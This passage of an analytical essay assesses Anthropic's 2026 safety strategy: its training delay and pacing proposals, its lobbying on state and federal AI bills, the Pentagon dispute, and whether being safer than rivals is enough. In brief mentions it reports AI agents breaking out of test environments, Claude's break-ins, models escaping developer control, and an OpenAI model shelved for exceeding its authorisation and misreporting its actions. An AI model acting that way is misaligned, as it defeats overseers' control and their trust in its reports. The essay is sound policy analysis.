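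There is also a legal reason to involve governments. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to release better models more slowly could look like such an agreement.

Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, but both companies could benefit from good rules as well as bad ones, so judging the rules by their details is better than judging them by the companies' motives.

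### What the solo measures achieve

The nonprofit AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has tried to calculate the effect of Anthropic's voluntary steps (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It estimates that delaying the first stage of training by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although it thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models during the delay, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress.

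The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect in this model, though it sounds like a smaller measure. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each new AI model would start helping with research later, so the delays would add up across generations. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

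These results come from a speculative model with very wide uncertainty, and its creators favour a much longer slowdown. But the reasoning behind the comparison is sound, because once AI does much of the research, limiting the use of new models inside the company slows progress more directly than delaying a single training run.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Unlike Lifland, he is judging the delay by its effect on Anthropic's lead, which could shrink by a good part even if the delay does little to postpone dangerous AI.

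A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the pause might be safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of training and planned to spend the next few weeks refining those models anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. METR's embedded staff could provide a better check by comparing the company's compute schedules from before and after the decision. If the earlier schedule already had training starting in January, that would support the suspicion.

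### Who goes first

Critics' main complaint about the pacing plan is that every company wants a slowdown but none will start a substantial one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the people who signed the July statement acknowledged that no single developer could risk slowing down first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that pacing is "not something they will do on their own", apart from the embedded evaluators. The later training delay and waiting period make this a little too strong, but they were small, which supports the general point.

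Companies have sometimes matched a step that another took first. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits on this loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded "in kind" by publishing Anthropic's figures.

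These exchanges show that going first can work when a developer gives up little by doing so. Sharing a graph is a far smaller sacrifice than leaving a data centre idle. Kaplan also warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay under the limit while its models became much better at programming or research.

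Anthropic's six-week delay is a first move that requires more sacrifice, and it could show how its rivals respond when one company slows down. If they use the time to pull ahead, Anthropic's fear of pausing alone will look more justified. If they announce their own delays, or the order of the leading companies barely changes, it will be harder to argue that a longer pause would be useless. OpenAI's own safety problems also delayed it this autumn, which makes the result harder to interpret.

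Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies could resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do so much good.

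Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, American companies could gain most of that time by slowing down together. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so American companies would use up their lead over China long before they had solved the problem.

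### Whether rivals would have advanced anyway

Anthropic's main defence is that others would have built these systems without it. If it stopped today, OpenAI, Google and others would very likely carry on, since they would still have the money, staff and computers.

But Anthropic could have made AI arrive sooner even if somebody else would eventually have built it. Seven months is a long time when Amodei is worried about what could happen within six to 12 months. So it matters how much later each capability would have appeared without Anthropic, and whether people would have used the extra time well.

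The defence also treats rivals' progress as independent of Anthropic's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If trailing companies learn from leading ones, Anthropic's own work creates some of the competition it cites as a reason to hurry.

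One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical version of Anthropic's argument, using illustrative figures. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But if Anthropic has a one in three chance of developing it first, its presence raises the overall chance of success only from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also rushes the whole field enough to lower everyone's chances by more than seven percentage points, the world would be better off without it, even though it is the safer company.

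Evidence about timing would help settle this. A lawsuit or an official investigation might uncover rivals' internal plans, which could show whether those companies brought forward training runs or shortened tests after Claude 3 Opus or Mythos. Outsiders can also check how soon other companies reached the same abilities. Anthropic probably changed little if several of them independently had a model like Mythos within weeks, but its contribution was larger if they took most of a year and built on what Anthropic had shown them.

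### Whether safety research needs the best models

Anthropic's other defence is its founding argument that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei says that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have been like trying to understand human psychology through "experiments on bacteria", because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. This argument has held up well, since agents that break out of their test environments give researchers something to study that a simple chatbot could not.

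The need to study capable models is a reason to have access to them, but not necessarily to build the most capable one. The early policy, as Branwen describes it, would have met this need, since Anthropic could have studied its best models without selling them. Researchers could also study another company's models, but they would need deep access to the weights and the training process, which rivals may not provide.

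Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If he is right, safety researchers have plenty to study before they need stronger models, which weakens the case for hurrying to the next generation.

Anthropic could test the argument by listing its most important safety results and recording the weakest model on which its researchers could have found each one. The defence would be strong if most of the results needed a model that was the best in the world at the time. If researchers could have found most of them on models a year old, Anthropic would need a different reason to be at the front. The six-week delay is a smaller test, because Anthropic says it will use the time to improve security and alignment, and METR is in a position to report what the company actually did.

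## Criticism of its lobbying and its military work

Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly because doing so gives it influence over policy. It has used that influence to support several state safety laws, but it also helped to weaken one bill. In 2026 it circulated another bill that critics thought would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Those limits still allow Claude to help choose targets, as long as a person makes the final decision.

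### State laws

The main state bills on frontier AI would have required these things of Anthropic:

| Bill | Main duties | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024, vetoed) | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Endorsed it |
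| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Write a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Raised concerns while legislators were considering it |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Undergo independent audits, among other duties | Endorsed it |

SB 1047 caused the biggest argument. As first written, it would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. In a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on LessWrong, Anthropic asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the state to punish companies for catastrophes they had caused, because developers were still working out which precautions were best.

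If a developer skipped its bioweapons tests, pre-harm enforcement would let the state take it to court before it released the model. With deterrence alone, the state would have to wait for an attack and hope that fear of a lawsuit had made the developer careful. Deterrence works fairly well for ordinary accidents, but a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company is worth, and a court couldn't collect the difference.

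Anthropic's own scaling policy at the time required safeguards before any harm occurred, so the company was asking for a law looser than its own rules. Anthropic could reply that a company can fix a bad rule in weeks, while a legislature may take years.

Legislators made some of the changes to SB 1047, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to "kill and water down" helpful regulation. "Water down" is a fair description of Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, but "kill" is not. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI got an F in the July Index, publicly supported it.

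Anthropic was the first major technology company to endorse SB 53, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic backs California's SB 53 AI bill*. The law lets developers decide most of the commitments in their safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so it would have to change little to comply.

The political damage was probably greater. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a draft order from President Trump that blamed such laws on proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning one that frightens the public into accepting rules that suit the company asking for them. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that supporting SB 53 was "politically perilous" and that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Legislators who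 took part in the negotiations could confirm or deny the second claim.

Anthropic was less helpful to the RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that some definitions were too broad or unclear, and that a company might not get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan. Unlike SB 53, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's support for SB 315 is better evidence that it will accept real constraints, because an outside auditor can find problems that a company would prefer not to publish.

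### The leaked federal bill

The biggest dispute in Washington is over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Amodei opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reports that in June the company told Congress not to override them without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The company also called for stronger government powers that month, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

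On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the draft represented the proposals Anthropic had been making since June.

The draft would have overridden state laws that govern frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the subjects covered as public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would have kept their child-safety and civil-rights laws.

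Under the draft, the federal government would have had to go through several steps to stop a dangerous model:

1. An independent evaluator, whom the developer could pay, finds an imminent risk and reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. The department makes its own case to a federal court. It has to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
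3. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

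The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle than the casualty figure, since a real AI catastrophe would probably hurt far more than 50 people. If experts thought a model had a one in ten chance of helping someone start a pandemic within two years, the risk would be enormous, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it was not imminent. The requirement would make it harder for the government to act early, when it had more time.

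Critics also objected to the rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which takes no payment for its work at the company, is better than the minimum in Anthropic's draft. But a less careful developer could have met the legal requirement by hiring the most lenient firm.

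The draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With many state laws gone too, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Congress usually moves slowly, so this is a strange choice for a company that thinks AI might soon build its own successors.

The critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft was better on the security of AI companies, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. The last two are close to Anthropic's main worries about loss of control, so the draft was more than an attempt to avoid regulation.

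The FRONTIER Act has some of the same faults. Hashim says its approach to pre-emption is mostly similar to that of Anthropic's draft, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier version of the act "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. Anthropic's draft is worse for safety overall than the act because it combined similar pre-emption with weaker federal powers.

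### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had turned its published ideas into legal language because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The company would rewrite the pre-emption section to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

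Cimino also said that the thresholds for damage and casualties came directly from California law. The numbers did, but in SB 53 they help define the risks that a company must address in its safety framework, whereas in Anthropic's draft they determined when the government could stop a model. A threshold for requiring paperwork can reasonably be much lower than one for a ban, so copying it from SB 53 does little to justify either its level or the added requirement that the risk be imminent.

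Cimino said courts should be able to block models quickly in an emergency but should also guard against abuse. He compared this to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that those hazards are ordinary in size, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He adds that even in workplace safety, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

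Anthropic has good reason to worry about government abuse. Within days of Claude Fable 5's public release in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. The Pentagon had also punished the company in March. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. But a law could guard against both dangers by letting the government stop a model immediately and requiring a judge to review the decision within days. The draft instead required the government to win in court before it could stop a model.

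When Calvin cited the draft among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. In December he went further, saying that his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. This makes it less likely that he was deliberately saying one thing in public and another in private. It is also worrying that Anthropic gave Congress a proposal on when the government may stop a dangerous model without its chief executive having checked it.

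The episode is poor evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice its own interests for safety, since the weakest parts of the draft would have protected the company. Anthropic's promise to revise the draft shows that it responds to criticism, but critics could respond only because somebody leaked the text.

### Comparison with its rivals' lobbying

The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with "generally positive policy engagement" and describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation. This helped Anthropic's information-sharing grade, which came too early to reflect the leaked bill.

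The comparison with rivals still seems right. In 2025 OpenAI urged California to align its rules with federal and global frameworks rather than add its own. OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, as Anthropic did, but a trade association that represents Google and Meta opposed the bill. One reviewer called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy".

Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties who support AI guardrails. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any such group, so the comparison is partly between Anthropic as a company and Brockman as an individual.

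By the relative standard, Anthropic has the best lobbying record of the three. By the absolute standard, its support for a law matters less than whether the law could stop a dangerous model. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and Anthropic sought to weaken SB 1047, which came closer to letting the state intervene early.

### From military supplier to "supply chain risk"

Anthropic began working with the US military earlier than many of its rivals. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In June 2025 it launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse fewer requests involving classified material. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI,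 Google and xAI received similar contracts.

Anthropic would not allow this work to include using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States, which it considers incompatible with democratic values. It also would not allow fully autonomous weapons, because it thinks today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without human judgement.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept a contract permitting "any lawful use". Claude had reportedly appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, which reportedly helped start the dispute. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and Anthropic lost the contract.

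The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company. A memo of 6 March ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 10 March, calling the designation illegal retaliation for protected speech, and won an injunction that month. The litigation was still going on in June.

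One reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force, while a software company does not. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, similarly argues that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" to make these decisions than its suppliers. But a supplier can accept the government's authority over military operations and still decline to sell a product for a particular use. The law may not settle the question either. Anthropic argues that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do.

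This refusal is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep its stated limits. The $200 million at stake was modest for a company of its size. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much in little more than a day, though its revenue was much smaller in February. The designation was a more serious threat because it could also deter other government agencies and companies that work for the military from using Anthropic's products. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview in April.

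Anthropic also held to this limit knowing that rivals could take its place. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks two days after Amodei's refusal, and by May it, Google and several others had agreed to let the military use their models on those networks for lawful operations. Fear of losing ground to less careful companies had helped persuade Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in the same month as the refusal. It accepted that risk in the Pentagon dispute, which shows that it can apply an absolute standard when it considers a use bad enough.

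The refusal may also have influenced Anthropic's rivals. After a public backlash, OpenAI added language to its deal saying that its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The backlash was the more direct cause, but Anthropic's dispute had made the contract terms a public issue. This modestly supports the idea of a race to the top, although the word "intentionally" means the restriction does not cover unintentional surveillance by OpenAI's customer.

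### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal, an attack during the US military campaign in Iran hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab at least twice. The Future of Life Institute puts the death toll at 175 to 180 people, mostly girls aged seven to 12. Elsewhere in the Index, it says the attack reportedly killed around 120 children.

According to the institute's evidence file, reporting by *The Washington Post* suggested Claude may have been involved in targeting the school. The US military used Claude inside Maven Smart System, which Palantir helped to provide. When the institute compiled the file, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied a role, and the military was still investigating. Even if the military used Claude in the campaign, Claude might have ranked targets, summarised intelligence or done nothing connected with the school.

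The review panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including this reported link. That criticism is stronger than the claim that Claude contributed to the deaths, which remains unproven.

In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about the company's possible role. He said that he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had kept the final decision.

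Those two answers are consistent only if he was describing the kind of use that Anthropic permits. If he didn't know how the military had used Claude, he couldn't know how carefully anyone had checked its work. His answer also shows that Anthropic was not objecting to AI-assisted targeting when it refused in February. The military could keep using Claude for that purpose under the existing arrangements, and the later order to remove Claude allowed 180 days for the removal.

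### Where the limits stop

A human decision can be a strong safeguard or a very weak one. If an officer has to approve 500 suggested targets in a ten-hour shift, that leaves 72 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to discover that a building is now a school. Anthropic's rule would still allow such a weapon because it would not be fully autonomous.

Anthropic's own reason for the rule makes this gap harder to defend. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, some of its suggestions will be wrong, and the officer has to catch them. Whether the officer can do that depends on how much time and independent information they have, and the two published limits don't set a minimum for either.

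The limit on surveillance is also narrow, since it covers mass surveillance inside the United States but not abroad. An Iranian or French citizen could reasonably ask why mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values only when the targets are in America. The ban on autonomous weapons may be temporary, since Anthropic bases it on the reliability of today's models and could drop it if later models are more reliable.

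Anthropic says its national security work helps democracies defend themselves against autocratic adversaries. It acted on this view when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue. It also says the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. An AI company that approved each strike would need access to secret intelligence and would have no democratic mandate, so critics shouldn't want that either.

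A supplier can learn how its product performed without directing military operations. Anthropic could ask the Pentagon for a minimum standard of human review and a confidential report whenever Claude may have contributed to civilian deaths. The Pentagon might refuse, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether those terms were worth losing a customer over, as it did with its two existing limits.

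## Does being safer than rivals count as being safe enough?

Anthropic might make the world safer by competing at the frontier and still be building something too dangerous to build. The main defence of the company is that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. That could be true even if a catastrophe were likely in both cases.

### The defence in five premises

The full argument needs five premises:

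1. Companies will build frontier AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. The risk depends on which company leads.
3. Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would probably lead in its place.
4. Being at the frontier lets Anthropic raise other companies' standards.
5. These gains exceed the harm Anthropic does by making the race faster.

In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the theory that the world would face less risk from AI with the company than without it. This is a relative standard, since Anthropic only has to improve on the alternative to meet it.

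The first premise is hard to dispute if it means that OpenAI and Google would carry on after Anthropic closed, but people often use it to mean more. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for ruling out most attempts to change course and "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies to Amodei that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. One company can't stop the others by leaving, but governments might be able to stop all of them. The premise is therefore a better argument for staying in the race than for giving up on ending it.

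Amodei supports the second premise by arguing that developers choose which safeguards to build, how carefully to train a model and whether to release it. This is convincing for misuse, because a company that filters out bioweapons questions is safer than one that doesn't. But for loss of control, a careful developer is safer only if somebody knows how to keep a very capable system under control.

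There is decent evidence for the third premise, though the July Index found almost no difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in planning for the control of future systems. Even CA23 (2026), a harsh pseudonymous critic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday behaviour. But today's OpenAI may be the wrong comparison. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its safety researchers would probably be working for its rivals, which might then be more careful than they are now.

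### The break-even point

An inequality combines the premises. Let rA be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic leads, and rB the risk if a rival leads. Competing raises Anthropic's chance of leading by s. This reduces the overall risk by s(rB − rA), because in that share of cases the world faces Anthropic's risk instead of a rival's. Let g be the further reduction in risk from rivals that improve because of Anthropic's example, and let a be the risk Anthropic adds by speeding up the race. Competing makes the world safer only if s(rB − rA) + g exceeds a.

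Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose Anthropic raises its chance of leading by 20 percentage points (s = 0.2), the risk is 20% under a rival and 15% under Anthropic, and better rivals reduce the risk by half a percentage point (g = 0.005). The first term is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, and adding g gives 0.015. Competing is then worthwhile if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points of risk.

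Suppose it adds one point. If Anthropic would otherwise have had no chance of leading, competing reduces the overall risk from 20% to 19.5%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that reduction is a huge benefit, equivalent to saving 40 million lives. But the world would still face a nearly one in five chance of catastrophe, a risk no regulator would accept from a power station.

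The limit changes a lot with the assumptions. In this table, g stays at 0.005:

| Assumption | s | rB | rA | Most risk that racing can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Anthropic would be almost perfectly safe | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.043 |
| Anthropic barely affects who leads | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| Alignment is too hard for any current developer | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

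A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that Amodei might put the risk below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first under his leadership. In the example, reducing rA from 15% to 1% nearly triples the harm from racing that Anthropic can accept. The leaders of every other developer can do the same calculation for their own company. They can't all be right, because one company can raise its chance of leading only by lowering another's, but each of them still speeds up the race.

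If alignment is too hard for any current developer, the first term disappears because the result is about equally bad whoever wins. Anthropic's ranking is then little help in deciding whether it should be building these systems. The gain from improving rivals probably shrinks too, since copying Anthropic's methods won't help if the methods don't work, though the gain could still be large if rivals copied a willingness to stop. Racing could also do more harm than usual, because it leaves less time in which people might solve the problem.

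The ranking also matters less if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, since even a fairly careless company could then do it. Companies could still differ in how well they prevented misuse, or in how they used the power that advanced AI gave them. CA23 concedes that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one if the risk from misalignment is negligible.

Between these extremes, Anthropic's advantage depends partly on having time to be careful. CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then spend its lead on alignment research before going further. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If Anthropic is safer mainly because it would stop to do this research, such a short lead brings rA much closer to rB.

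### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, the same dispute took place in public. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode, was unhappy with how Anthropic had answered criticism of its leaked draft bill. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Calvin wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied on X two days later.

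| Calvin's items | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. A team designing its own chips<br>2. Compute deals worth $500 billion<br>3. Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks<br>4. Heavy spending of compute on speeding up AI research | These are ordinary business and predate his call for a slower pace |
| 5. Dropping the pause commitment<br>6. Creating a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
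| 7. Blaming "misconfiguration" for Claude's break-ins in a letter to Congress<br>8. Saying that "you can't do safety from second place"<br>9. Giving Congress a draft bill that would override state laws and make models hard to block | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei was gracious about the criticism. He wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". But he also said that what Anthropic had done for safety over the past year, at commercial cost, far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's own nine items:

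1. Anthropic supported SB 53 and other state laws when AI regulation was unpopular.
2. It put very strict biological safeguards on its models.
3. It delayed the general release of its Mythos models.
4. It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its proposals for regulating advanced AI.
5. It refused the Pentagon's contract terms.
6. It supported export controls on AI chips.
7. It refused to sell to companies based in China.
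8. It published extensive reports on its models.
9. It contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Constantin reports some of the drawbacks of these measures. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Claude's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview, which made the delay before general release about four months. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so defenders had only a limited head start.

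Calvin's first five items concern how fast Anthropic is moving and whether it would stop, while Amodei's mostly concern misuse, customers, disclosure and public policy. Only the Mythos delay held back a model, and none of the nine limited what the company trained. In terms of the inequality, Amodei gave reasons to think rA is low and g is high, while Calvin mostly gave reasons to think a is high. Both could be right. Neither tried to estimate how much each item changed the risk, which would be necessary to show that one list outweighs the other.

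Anthropic has since taken further steps relevant to Calvin's complaints about speed. Besides delaying its next training run, it has moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Nolan reports. Most came from teams that train and run its models. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Taking experts away from building models slows progress more directly than anything on Amodei's October list.

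### What a sacrifice can prove

Economists call an act a costly signal if someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Amodei's list contains several good examples. A company that cared only about profit would have been unlikely to refuse the Pentagon's terms, turn away hundreds of millions of dollars from Chinese-owned customers and give up part of its lead over its rivals, all within about a year.

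Amodei acknowledges that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. A desire for a good reputation could explain most of them, because people who worry about AI may prefer to work for Anthropic or buy from it. The company's shares also rose on the news that it was delaying its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, but if investors reward a precaution, it is less of a sacrifice than it looks. Still, the decisions together are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

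The money Anthropic has given up for safety is much weaker evidence that its precautions are good enough than that it takes the risks seriously. Suppose a town spends half its budget on a flood wall three metres high, beside a river that can rise by five metres. The spending shows that the council takes floods seriously, but the town could still flood. To judge whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate, outsiders need to know how much risk remains, and they can't work that out from how much money the company gave up.

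The published reports are an exception because Anthropic estimates the remaining risk in some of them. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, which is better evidence of adequate safety than the other eight items combined. But this evidence is about existing models, and Calvin was asking what Anthropic would do with later ones.

Sincerity does matter for later models, because Anthropic's policy now leaves so much to its leaders' judgement. Sincere leaders are more likely to stop when they see clear evidence of danger. But they could still miss the evidence or disagree about whether it was clear. A long record of sacrifice might also make them too confident in their judgement.

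### Whether rivals follow

Amodei's theory of the race to the top is partly about recruitment. In his November essay, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has published, and Anthropic's public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

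This is plausible, because a small number of researchers can choose between several rich employers. But in this account Amodei doesn't name any practice that a rival adopted after losing candidates. Two or three dated examples would make the claim much easier to test.

Scaling policies are the best-documented case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's in 2023, but all three companies later made important safeguards depend partly on what competitors did. They accepted strong-sounding rules when no model was close to triggering them, then loosened the rules as models became more capable. Anthropic's example may well have persuaded its rivals to write policies, but it did not keep any of the three companies committed to the most demanding safeguards.

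In Anthropic's favour, legislators built on the policies, and a company can't revise a law the way it revises its own policy. If Anthropic's first policy made those laws more likely or more demanding, g is larger than the companies' retreat suggests. CA23 also says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This is more persuasive than Amodei's account because CA23 calls the overall strategy "deeply flawed".

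OpenAI also followed Anthropic's lead on embedded evaluators, though with narrower agreements. Amodei notes that the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

The race to the top should work best for precautions that help a company attract staff or customers. A rival can improve its reputation by copying Anthropic's whistleblowing policy without giving up much, but if it copied a year-long pause, it could lose its customers to companies that didn't pause. Market pressure is therefore weakest for a long pause, the precaution that would matter most if nobody could make the next generation of models safe. Amodei's turn to legislation this autumn is consistent with this, because a law can require precautions that would lose a company customers if it adopted them alone.

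### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic isn't the only company to have given something up. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had been expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month.

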